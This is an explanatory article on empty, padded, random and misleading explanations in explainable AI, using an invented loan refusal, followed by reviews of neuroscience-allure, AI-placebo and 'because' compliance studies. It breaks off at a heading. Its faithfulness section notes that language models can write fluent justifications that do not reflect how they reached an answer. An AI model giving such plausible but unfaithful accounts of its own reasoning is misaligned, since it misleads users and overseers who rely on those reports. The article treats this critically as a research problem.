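# Irrelevant technical detail and empty reasons in AI explanations

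## What separates a real reason from an empty one?

Explainable AI is a field that tries to make the output of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. When a bank scores loan applications with software, for instance, explainable AI supplies methods for giving a reason for a refusal. Psychologists have found that people sometimes accept weak reasons. In one famous experiment, people let a stranger go ahead of them at a copier after hearing a "because" followed by no real reason. In later experiments, readers rated bad explanations of human behaviour more highly when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. Other researchers dispute how large and how general both effects are. Applying these findings to AI requires careful wording, because a "bad explanation" can be empty, over-technical, arbitrary or false, and a reader can like a text without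 believing it, or act on it without learning anything.

### What an explanation is for

People usually want an explanation so they can do something with it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists questions that prompt the request: how the system works, what it just did, what it will do next, what to do if it gets something wrong, and what it would have done if some fact had been different. The paper concludes that being an explanation depends on what the listener already knows and is trying to achieve, and is "not a property of statements". A sentence that helps one person can therefore be useless to another.

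AI systems attract these questions because few people can see how they work. Hoffman and colleagues point out that managers could follow a simple statistical model well enough to defend its results to shareholders and regulators, but can no longer do so with machine learning. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of the field, lists reasons developers ask, including to find flaws in a model, improve it and discover something new in the data. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (2022) cites legal and social reasons. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to give affected people relevant information about their algorithms, and bias is hard to spot in a system that gives no reasons.

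Much of the field has also hoped that explanations will make people trust AI. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on trust, calls this hope the explainability-trust hypothesis and finds it one-sided. An explanation can help a user see that a prediction is right or that it is wrong, but a researcher who sets out to raise trust attends only to the right predictions. An explanation also succeeds when it exposes a bad decision and the user's trust drops as a result.

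### One refused loan, six letters

In this invented example, Ines earns €4,000 a month and pays €1,920 of it, or 48%, towards existing debts. She applies for a loan at a bank that runs every application through a machine-learning model and refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. She meets all the bank's other conditions and knows that software makes the decision. The bank could send her any of six letters, each opening with "We cannot offer you this loan".

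| Kind of explanation | How the letter goes on | What Ines can predict | What she can check | What she can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (nothing) | Nothing | Nothing | She can only guess |
| Placebic | "because the algorithm assessed your application" | Nothing | Nothing she doubted | She can only guess |
| Padded with superfluous detail | "because our gradient-boosted ensemble of 800 decision trees assessed your application" | Nothing | The type of model, if the bank lets her | She can only guess |
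| Informative | "because your debt payments take 48% of your income and our limit is 40%" | A refusal at any figure above 40% | Both amounts, against her payslips and bank statements | Cut her payments by €320 a month, or raise her income to €4,800 |
| Random | "because of how long you have lived at your address" (the software drew one line of the form by lot) | She will predict wrongly | The date she moved in, which is correct and irrelevant | She may wait for years to no purpose |
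| Misleading | "because you have been in your job for less than two years" (the bank has no such rule) | An approval after two years, which will not come | Her start date, which seems to confirm the reason | She waits, applies again and gets another refusal |

The placebic letter is empty only for someone in Ines's position. If she had thought that a clerk read her form, she would have learned something from the letter, but not why she was refused. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, built their placebic texts on this principle for an experiment about the best age to start drawing a US Social Security pension. One text read "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". Participants saw it after the screen had already shown them that 70 was the best age. The informative, or "actionable", version pointed to the person's long lifespan and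 to the larger monthly payments that come with waiting. Participants could apply that reasoning to the next case. Circular explanations are similar to placebic texts in that they restate the finding they should explain, as in "we refused you because you did not qualify".

Padding is harder to classify, because the jargon in the table may be true and even new to Ines, yet have no bearing on her refusal. The bank could also put the 800 decision trees before the informative sentence, and she could still act on the 48% and the 40% if she found them. Readers differ in how easily such wording misleads them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis, where a layperson may find an explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed.

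Random and misleading letters both misdirect Ines, but they are produced differently. If the form has twelve lines, the lottery will pick the true reason for about one refused applicant in twelve. Two people with identical files will often get different letters, so they could discover the problem by comparing them. A misleading reason can be the same for everybody and sound like sensible banking. Shymanski and colleagues distinguish both from placebic texts and consider both generally unsuitable as baselines in experiments. That seems right, because a placebic sentence makes no false claim, and a false reason may leave a user worse off than an empty one would.

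### Faithful or merely plausible

Ines would probably find the misleading letter convincing. Researchers distinguish two properties that people often combine when they call an explanation "good". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses plausibility to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness to mean how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. The job-tenure letter is plausible but unfaithful. A complete log of the bank's calculations would be faithful, but Ines couldn't do anything with it. An explanation can also be faithful when the system is wrong. If the bank had mistyped her income, a letter quoting the resulting percentage would accurately report a mistaken calculation, which would let her catch the mistake.

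Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying reasons for the model's own. They also invented a system to show why user experiments cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. The system "explains" its answers by highlighting parts of a text, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to believe the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers. Better decisions therefore show that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct answers, which is useful to know, but they don't show that the explanations are faithful.

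The distinction between real and empty reasons has become more pressing because large language models can write a fluent justification for anything they produce. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) explains why it is hard to check whether such a justification is faithful to the model's true reasons. Nobody has a record of those reasons to compare it with, and many models are too large or too closed for the usual ways of looking inside. Researchers instead change the input, for example by deleting the words that the explanation cites, and see whether the answer changes. In an opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this works well for language models, whose answers can vary from one run to the next and can flip when someone removes a comma. They would rather ask whether an explanation helps people make better decisions, but they still want explanations to be faithful, because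 nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

### Six things a study can measure

Satisfaction is a user's rating of how good or helpful an explanation was. Hoffman and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, and wrote a questionnaire to measure it. Their draft included the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details". Many of the 35 specialists who reviewed the draft found that item confusing, and the researchers recalculated their results without it, leaving eight items, none of which covers irrelevant detail.

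Stated trust is how much confidence users say they have in the system. Felt understanding is how well they think they understand it, and it overlaps with satisfaction so much that some questionnaires mix the two. Researchers measure tested understanding by asking questions that have right answers. Suppose Ines received the placebic letter, found it prompt and polite, and gave it full marks on all three ratings. If a researcher then asked whether the bank would accept her if she paid off a credit card that costs her €200 a month, she would have no way to tell. With the informative letter, she could work out that her payments would still take 43% of her income and that the bank would still refuse her.

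Measuring reliance and accuracy requires a person who makes decisions with the system's help, such as a loan officer at the same bank. Reliance is how often she follows the software's recommendations, and accuracy is how often the final decisions are right. Suppose the software handles 100 files and gets 20 wrong. An officer who accepts every recommendation has a reliance of 100% and an accuracy of 80%. Her colleague accepts 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so his reliance is 75% and his accuracy is 85%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice, as he did 5 times, and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, as he did 10 times. Appropriate reliance means distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

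Trust and reliance also diverge among real participants. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because it was available at two in the morning. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants' stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how readily they followed the AI's advice (a correlation of 0.425). Those who trusted the system more also made less use of the underlying evidence. Trust ratings therefore provide some information about behaviour, but they are a poor substitute for observing it.

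Labels don't help much here, because papers use them differently. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), which describes the measures used in an explainable-AI programme of the US military research agency DARPA, has a single "trust/reliance" class that consists mostly of attitudes. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) defines reliance as the user's willingness to hand control to the model. Neither is the same as counting the recommendations a user accepts.

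### Reading the experiments

In a between-subjects experiment, each participant gets one version of the explanation and the researchers compare groups. Shymanski and colleagues, for example, split 189 people into three groups of 63. In a within-subjects experiment, every participant sees all the versions. This cancels out differences between people, so the experiment needs fewer of them, but seeing one version may affect how they respond to the next. The choice matters a good deal for empty explanations because an empty reason looks emptier beside a full one, and Ines, who gets only one letter, can't make that comparison.

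An effect size measures how big a difference is. The most common, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For right-or-wrong answers, researchers often report an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

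*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models, standing in for lay readers, judged how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. Adding a written explanation to the figures gave an odds ratio of 0.83 for a correct judgment, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.48. The explanation may therefore have roughly halved the odds of a correct judgment, raised them by about half, or had no effect. A non-significant result like this one does not show that two conditions are equal, which requires an equivalence test.

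Lukassen and colleagues also used a placebo control, a condition with placebic explanations. Comparing informative explanations with none at all mixes the effect of the text's content with the effect of having any text. A placebo control lets researchers separate the two.

### Believing in an assistant that does not exist

The term "placebic explanation" is easy to confuse with the placebo effect of AI, in which people perform better because they believe an AI is helping them. A placebic explanation is a text, and the system it accompanies may work very well. In experiments on the placebo effect of AI, participants believe they have a working system when there is none.

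Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, participants worked on word puzzles both with and without the supposed support of an adaptive AI. No AI actually helped them. Participants expected to do better when they believed they had AI support, and those with higher expectations solved more puzzles. The second finding is a correlation, and people who are good at puzzles may simply have expected to do well.

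The best-known follow-up is *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023), from Aalto University in Finland. In the experiment, 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen, once with a sham AI switched on and once with it off. They were told that the AI read their stress through electrodes on their fingers and adjusted the pace of the task. One group was told that it improved performance, the other that it was unreliable and made performance worse. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and both did, but only slightly. Average reaction time was 604 milliseconds with the AI "on" and 611 with it "off" (an effect size of 0.12), and accuracy was 90.07% against 89.35%. Practice had a larger effect, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

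Coverage of the study has tended to claim more than its results support. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's headline, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, leaves out how small the boost was. The article also mentions an online replication with similar results, but that replication measured only what people expected and never had them do the task. Only 27 of the 64 participants in the original study said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the speed advantage was no different among the doubters, which is odd if belief produced it. However, the researchers asked about belief only after revealing the trick, so some of the doubt may be hindsight.

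In a newer experiment, describing a device as AI-enhanced raised people's expectations but did not reliably change their performance. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions: plain, "enhanced with predictive AI", and guided by a sensor that supposedly read their body signals. On a scale from 1 to 7, expected performance rose from 3.61 for the plain mouse to 5.57 and 5.64 for the two AI descriptions, so the more elaborate one raised expectations barely more than the other. Speed, errors, perceived workload and perceived usability showed no reliable difference. However, the study was designed to detect a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed one as small as Aalto's.

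## Does irrelevant neuroscience make an explanation seem better, and why?

The best-known research on superfluous detail concerns explanations of human behaviour. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. The seductive allure effect, named after this paper, is the tendency of such detail to make an explanation seem better. Later researchers have mostly replicated the effect with written neuroscience, but it is smaller than its fame suggests and increases people's satisfaction with an explanation more than their belief in it.

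### One finding, four explanations

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues described 18 findings from psychology and wrote an informative explanation (which they called "good") and a circular one for each. Each explanation had a plain version and a version with added neuroscience that was irrelevant to the logic. Participants rated how satisfying they found the explanations on a scale from −3 to +3.

One of the 18 findings is the "curse of knowledge". In the research behind it, people read a list of facts that about half of the population knows, said which ones they knew, and estimated how many other people would know them. They overestimated this for the facts they knew. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, for example, might think 80% of people know it. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect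 in a classroom experiment*, used this item with German students. The table paraphrases its four versions and gives the students' average ratings, on a shorter scale from −2 to +2.

| Version | What the explanation says | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, plain | People find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, so they credit others with the same knowledge | 0.83 |
| Informative, with neuroscience | Brain scans trace the "curse" to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge; then the same reason as above | 0.28 |
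| Circular, plain | People judge their own knowledge well and make more mistakes about other people's | −0.04 |
| Circular, with neuroscience | The same sentence about brain scans; then the same restatement as above | 0.07 |

The sentence about brain scans adds nothing to the explanation because some part of the brain is active whenever people think. Knowing which part is active doesn't tell a reader why people overestimate what others know.

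The 2008 experiments tested 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred informative explanations to circular ones, with average ratings of 0.88 and −0.28, so people could generally tell a reason from a restatement. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations among the novices and the students, but not among the experts, who found informative explanations less satisfying when they contained neuroscience.

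### Repeating the experiment

*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports five online repeats of the 2008 experiment, with 797 people in all. Circular explanations were rated higher with neuroscience than without it every time, by between 0.16 and 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Pooling these results with the original gave a difference of 0.40 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.57. That is enough to move a circular explanation from just above the neutral midpoint to about 4.6, which is still short of very satisfying.

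The classroom results in the table look quite different. Väth and her colleagues handed out the four versions on paper slips in a compulsory lecture for biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen, and each student rated one. They collected 887 ratings between 2008 and 2022, except for two pandemic years. The plain informative version scored clearly highest. Adding the sentence about brain scans lowered its rating by 0.55 points and raised the circular version's by only 0.11.

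Perhaps the students recognized the padding because they were studying a science. This item may also be a weak test, because the sentence about brain scans is separate from the reasoning and easy to skip. One item can't settle the question, and the researchers ran no statistical test on these ratings. The averages also varied from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings, so any result from a few dozen people, including the 22 students of 2008, should be treated with caution.

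The odd classroom results led Väth and colleagues to run a preregistered online study, recording their hypotheses and design before they collected the data. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each participant rated up to four explanations, one of each version, drawn from all 18 findings. This time the familiar effect appeared. Neuroscience raised the ratings of people with less expertise, and its advantage shrank as expertise increased.

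However, two results differed from those of 2008. Neuroscience did not reliably help circular explanations more than informative ones, although the researchers had planned for 1,000 participants and may have had too few to detect a difference. The gap between informative and circular explanations was also narrow, with averages of 0.89 and 0.20 on the scale from −3 to +3. Which finding was being explained mattered about as much as the quality of the explanation. An experimenter who uses only three or four of the 18 findings could therefore get a strong effect or none, depending on which ones they use.

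### What sixty experiments add up to

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. It converts the experiments' results to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It excludes experts, so the result applies to laypeople. The average effect was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), measured in Hedges' g, which is close to Cohen's d but corrects for small samples.

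An effect of 0.25 is small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen person who read the version with neuroscience gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read the version without it. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

The average also doesn't show how much the results varied between experiments. Bennett and McLaughlin estimated that 87.2% of this variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new experiment would probably lie, ran from −0.22 to 0.72. Neuroscience may therefore make an explanation seem much better in some settings, while in others it may make no difference or make people like the explanation less.

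To find out where the differences came from, the two researchers removed eight outlying experiments and divided up the other 52.

| Experiments | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| The 52 left after removing outliers | 0.20 |
| Participants saw material both with and without neuroscience | 0.28 |
| Participants saw only one or the other | 0.18 |
| Only one or the other, rated for satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 |
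| Only one or the other, rated for convincingness or agreement | 0.09 |

The effect is stronger when people can compare explanations with and without the irrelevant neuroscience. They rarely do this outside an experiment, so the lower figure of 0.18 is probably the better estimate for ordinary reading.

Even that figure may be too high. The collection had more small experiments with strong effects than small experiments with none, which is often a sign that some null results went unpublished. Bennett and McLaughlin knew of four unpublished studies, and only one had found a significant effect. They also used the strongest neuroscience condition from each experiment that had several, which could raise the estimate. However, they averaged over informative and circular explanations, which would understate the effect on circular ones if neuroscience mainly helps those. They calculated that 5,270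 further null results would make the overall effect non-significant, which is good evidence that the effect exists but little evidence of its size.

### Satisfaction without conviction

People who read an explanation that mentioned the brain were more satisfied with it (0.28 in the table) and thought they understood it better, but they hardly agreed with it more (0.09). This gap between satisfaction and agreement matters more than the overall average.

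In an experiment reported in *Explaining the alluring influence of neuroscience information on scientific reasoning* (Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, 2014), participants read a mock news article about psychological research. Adding neuroscience did not make the article more convincing, and it raised ratings of the study's quality only modestly. It had a large effect (0.94) on how well people thought they understood the material, but they were no better at spotting a flaw in the study. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), summarizing their meta-analysis in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, similarly report that neuroscience gives laypeople a sense of satisfaction, familiarity and understanding without objectively improving their understanding.

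Bennett and McLaughlin suspect that a satisfaction rating reflects an emotional reaction to a text, while a question about agreement makes people think about the claim itself. The instructions may matter too. In one of the experiments with the largest effects, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) told participants that the findings came from solid, replicable research and asked them to judge only the explanations, so participants didn't have to decide whether anything was true.

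The figure of 0.09 may also be low because 11 of the 18 experiments behind it used brain pictures rather than text, and research on brain images shows that pictures have weak effects. All 11 used the same news article about lie detection or a version of it. The other seven experiments also found little effect on agreement, but the comparison would be cleaner if more of the 18 had used written neuroscience. The two researchers noticed the difference between satisfaction and agreement only after looking at their data, so it needs confirmation in an experiment designed to test it.

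Verdicts are a separate problem. In courtroom experiments, mock jurors read an invented criminal case, sometimes with evidence about the defendant's brain, and choose a verdict or a sentence. A brain abnormality can make a violent defendant seem both less to blame and more likely to do it again. Perricone and colleagues (2022) found that neuroscience had no overall effect on the length of sentences because two opposite reactions cancelled out. It led jurors to give longer sentences if they had read that prison serves to protect the public or rehabilitate the offender, but shorter ones if they had read that it serves as retribution. When Greene and Cahill (2012) gave jurors a choice between death and life imprisonment for highly dangerous defendants, neuropsychological evidence made death sentences much less common. Leniency carried little risk in this case because a life sentence still kept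 the defendant locked up.

Some of this evidence is relevant. A juror may have a good reason to treat a person with a damaged frontal lobe differently, but nobody has a good reason to prefer a restatement of the curse of knowledge because it mentions the frontal lobe.

People also resist neuroscience when they dislike its conclusion. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, showed 150 Americans a newspaper article about an invented experiment in which researchers scanned violent offenders' brains after they watched a video of either an execution or an inmate in solitary confinement. Half of the readers read that the scans differed and that the death penalty therefore deters crime. The other half read that the scans did not differ and that the death penalty does not deter crime. Opponents of the death penalty rated the neuroscience more highly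 when it counted against deterrence, and supporters when it counted in favour. In a further experiment, 149 people read about scans that supposedly showed whether a fetus can feel pain. Their ratings followed their views on abortion in the same way, and more strongly.

Every article in Scurich and Shniderman's study contained neuroscience, so their results can't show whether the brain scans made the articles more persuasive. They do show that people can still disagree with an article that includes a brain scan when they care about its subject. Few people have strong feelings about the curse of knowledge, which may be one reason irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of it seem better.

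### Brain pictures

The idea that pictures of the brain are especially persuasive goes back to another paper from 2008, McCabe and Castel's *Seeing is believing*. Participants read short accounts of research with a brain image, a different kind of graphic, or no picture. They found the research more credible when it came with a brain image.

One of the texts claimed that watching television could improve people's maths because both activities engage the temporal lobe. The argument is bad, but the picture supported it more than the bar chart did. The chart showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, whereas the picture showed that the active spots had a similar shape and position in both tasks. Some readers may have preferred the picture because it contained more information.

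McCabe and Castel avoided this problem in their third experiment, which compared an article with a brain image to the same article without one. The article was a real BBC report headlined "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". On a scale from 1 to 4, readers rated how far they agreed that brain imaging can work as a lie detector, and the image raised agreement by 0.26 points.

Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this result but had trouble obtaining it, so they repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. Many were online workers, and others were students or members of the public. In half of the experiments, the article included criticism from experts, because the original data suggested that the image had more influence when criticism was included. Combining the new data with McCabe and Castel's gave a difference of 0.07 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14, which would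 move a typical reader's rating from 2.77 to 2.84.

That is too small to matter in practice. The same researchers tested whether the public had become wary of neuroscience since 2008 by running five experiments on written neuroscience, which still had an effect. Bennett and McLaughlin also found no reliable decline over the years. Public wariness is therefore a less likely explanation than the lie-detection article already being so full of neuroscience that a picture had little to add. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had a similar result when they put an image next to an explanation that already mentioned the brain. The words raised the ratings, and the picture didn't raise them further.

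Comparison also seems to matter for pictures. Schweitzer and colleagues (2013) found a medium effect of 0.5 when participants saw a brain image after a version without one. Participants who saw the image first gave it practically the same rating as the version that followed.

### Longer, fancier or more prestigious?

In the 2008 experiments, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without it, so people may simply have liked longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this by writing long and short versions of both kinds. They padded the plain explanations with empty psychological wording and trimmed the ones about the brain. The participants, 204 students and 177 online workers, each read four explanations of the same length category, all with neuroscience or all without it.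 (These figures come from the methods section; the abstract gives smaller numbers for this experiment and for the two that followed.)

Long explanations were rated higher, averaging 0.34 on the scale from −3 to +3, against 0.12 for short ones. Adding neuroscience raised ratings by about the same amount, from 0.11 to 0.34, regardless of length. Both effects were much smaller than the difference between informative explanations, which averaged 0.58, and circular ones, which averaged −0.13. A preference for length therefore accounts for only part of the 2008 result.

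In their next experiment, Weisberg and colleagues had 260 people choose between an informative and a circular explanation of the same finding, or say that the two were equally good. People picked the informative one 63.5% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain and 72.0% of the time when both did, so mentioning the brain did not by itself stop them from recognizing the better explanation. But they picked it just 51.7% of the time when only the circular explanation mentioned the brain.

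The participants also explained their choices, and 84% of those who mentioned the brain treated it as a point in the explanation's favour. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another thought that brain scans seemed more accurate. This inference is partly reasonable, because the phrase "brain scans indicate" implies that somebody has taken measurements, and readers may conclude that the explanation has better support than one without any. But they wrongly assume that the measurements are relevant to the question.

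The researchers also tested whether people were just responding to technical words. They wrote one set of explanations that referred to "brain scans" and a "visual area" in ordinary language, and another that used as many technical terms as possible, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The 170 participants gave both sets practically the same rating, about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience, so any mention of the brain seemed to be enough to raise the rating. This result is less secure than the one on length, for two reasons. The ratings for explanations without neuroscience came from participants in the earlier experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people between that condition and the other two. They also didn't run an equivalence test, so they could have missed a small advantage for jargon.

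Prestige might also explain the effect, since neuroscience has expensive machines and a high reputation. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues compared superfluous neuroscience with superfluous information from the social and hard sciences, and explanations with neuroscience were rated higher. If prestige were the cause, adding physics should have raised ratings too. Man Without Qualities' *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), a blog post named after their paper, reproduces the conclusion that the bias is "specific to neuroscience" and that the discipline's prestige does not easily account for it. Weisberg and colleagues object that information from other fields may have looked out of place in an explanation of human behaviour, which could have lowered its ratings. If so, the finding would stand but would be weaker evidence against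 the prestige explanation.

### Causes one level down

A reductive explanation accounts for something by its parts or by more basic processes, as when a chemist explains the behaviour of molecules by their atoms. Many good scientific explanations are reductive. If people have learned to associate this form with quality, they may think better of any explanation that has it, even when the lower-level information doesn't help explain anything.

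Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) tested this beyond neuroscience in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. As Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) describe the experiment in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, it covered six fields: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers added irrelevant language from the next more basic field, so that an explanation in biology might contain irrelevant chemistry. Participants rated explanations with this language more highly across the sciences. The effect was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to explanations in psychology.

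In the 2018 study, 82 people read descriptions of scientific phenomena and chose methods that would help to investigate them, instead of rating explanations. The methods ranged from analysing atomic structure to analysing statistics about society. People mostly chose methods from the same field as the phenomenon or from the field immediately below it. This fits the finding by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues that hard science did less than neuroscience to make explanations of behaviour seem better, because neuroscience is only one level below psychology, while physics is several levels below. Participants also selected more methods for neuroscience phenomena than for others, which again suggests that neuroscience has some appeal of its own.

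A liking for lower-level causes therefore explains more of the evidence than length, jargon or prestige, but it doesn't explain why adding neuroscience to psychology has such a strong effect. One proposal is that many people are dualists without realising it, meaning that they think of the mind as separate from the brain. They would then find it revealing to read that a thought "happens in" the frontal lobe. The proposal is plausible, but experiments have found almost no connection between people's dualist beliefs and how strongly neuroscience affects them. Its defenders reply that implicit dualism is so common that people barely differ in it, which would make the idea very hard to test by comparing individuals.

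The appeal may also come from having a name for something. According to Weisberg and colleagues, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) found that people prefer explanations that include a vacuous label for the phenomenon. Molière mocked such explanations in the seventeenth century with a doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Some of the neuroscience in the 2008 experiments was not much better. It replaced a phrase about how people process faces with one about how the "fusiform face area" responds to faces, which names a brain region but gives no cause. No experiment has yet separated the appeal of a label from the appeal of a lower-level explanation by comparing labels from the same level as the phenomenon with labels from a lower level.

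The wording probably matters too. One of the four findings used in 2015 was the attentional blink, a lapse of attention. Adding neuroscience to its explanations had almost no effect on their ratings in either of the experiments that collected them. These explanations kept the neuroscience in a separate sentence, and several participants complained that this sentence had nothing to do with the rest. Neuroscience had a larger effect on ratings for a finding about babies' arithmetic, where an explanation said the parietal lobe governed the babies' expectations. Four findings are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that superfluous detail raises ratings most when the sentence presents it as a cause.

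### Who sees through it

A little education in neuroscience doesn't protect people from this effect. In the 2008 study, the students on the neuroscience course were, if anything, more easily impressed than the novices. In the 2015 choice experiment, participants chose correctly less often when only the circular explanation mentioned the brain, and this drop came mainly from the undergraduates. The undergraduates were also twice as likely as the online workers to cite the brain as a point in an explanation's favour. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that people who are learning what the brain does may be more inclined to see it as the cause of whatever they read about.

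Expertise helps people resist the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience, but only within their own field. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) found the effect among scientists judging work outside their discipline. From the research as a whole, Bennett and McLaughlin conclude that protection begins at about the level of a degree in a relevant subject. They found that no other trait consistently predicted resistance, including age, general education, enjoyment of hard thinking and scores on reasoning tests.

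Experts can still have trouble telling a reason from a restatement. In the 2019 experiment, they told them apart well on average, rating informative explanations at 1.53 and circular ones at −0.66. But in the online study by Väth and colleagues, greater expertise did not reliably widen the gap between the two, and some people with years in academia gave restatements a 2 or a 3, where 3 was the maximum. The researchers suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand their own subject. Perhaps some also supply the missing reason without noticing. An expert who reads that people misjudge what others know, for example, may already have an explanation in mind.

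### Equations, vaccines and jargon

Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) added meaningless mathematics to abstracts of research papers in biology and social science, and participants judged the abstracts better. A preference for lower-level causes doesn't easily explain this, because an equation isn't a smaller part of the thing being explained. Here people do seem to have taken technical language as a sign of quality. Weisberg and colleagues cite Eriksson's paper as further evidence that experts aren't fooled by irrelevant detail from their own field.

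According to Väth and colleagues, *The seductive allure of technical language* (Silas, Jones and colleagues, 2021) studied how explanations with irrelevant scientific language affect people's intention to get vaccinated, and found that poor communication had a significant effect on it. Silas and his colleagues worry that people spreading misinformation could use technical language to make nonsense persuasive. They still advise health authorities to write clearly and simply rather than try to compete by padding sound explanations.

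Research on jargon in general points the same way. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) call jargon "a barrier to effective science communication" in the title of their paper, and Väth and colleagues cite it, together with the vaccine study, as evidence that straightforward language works better than pompous language. This need not contradict Eriksson. Readers can easily skip a line of mathematics in an abstract and still be impressed by it. But a text full of unfamiliar words is hard to follow, and people who are struggling to follow an explanation have less reason to feel that they have understood it.

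## Do people comply with a request because of the word "because"?

The best-known experiment on placebic explanations tested whether people would comply with a request, whereas in most of the neuroscience experiments people rated how good an explanation seemed. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, reported that people about to use a copying machine were more likely to let a stranger go first if the stranger gave a reason, even an empty one. The study is thin evidence that the word "because" itself makes people comply, though many writers have treated it as proof. The empty reason helped only when the favour was small, and the comparison showing that it helped involved 30 people.

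### At the copier

The participants were 120 adults who came to use a copier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. When somebody had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, an experimenter walked up and asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages.

The researchers chose the wording of the request at random. Some participants heard only "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" Others heard the same request with a placebic reason, "because I have to make copies", which adds no information because people use a copier to make copies. The rest heard the request with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush".

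Langer and colleagues called the favour small if the participant had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and big if the participant had fewer. The table shows how many people agreed. The head counts follow from the percentages and group sizes in the paper.

| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Big | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
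| Both together | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than no reason for a big one. Even the real reason persuaded fewer than half of the people asked for a big favour. The size of the favour mattered more than the wording, with about 83% of people agreeing to a small favour and 30% to a big one.

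### How the big favour got lost

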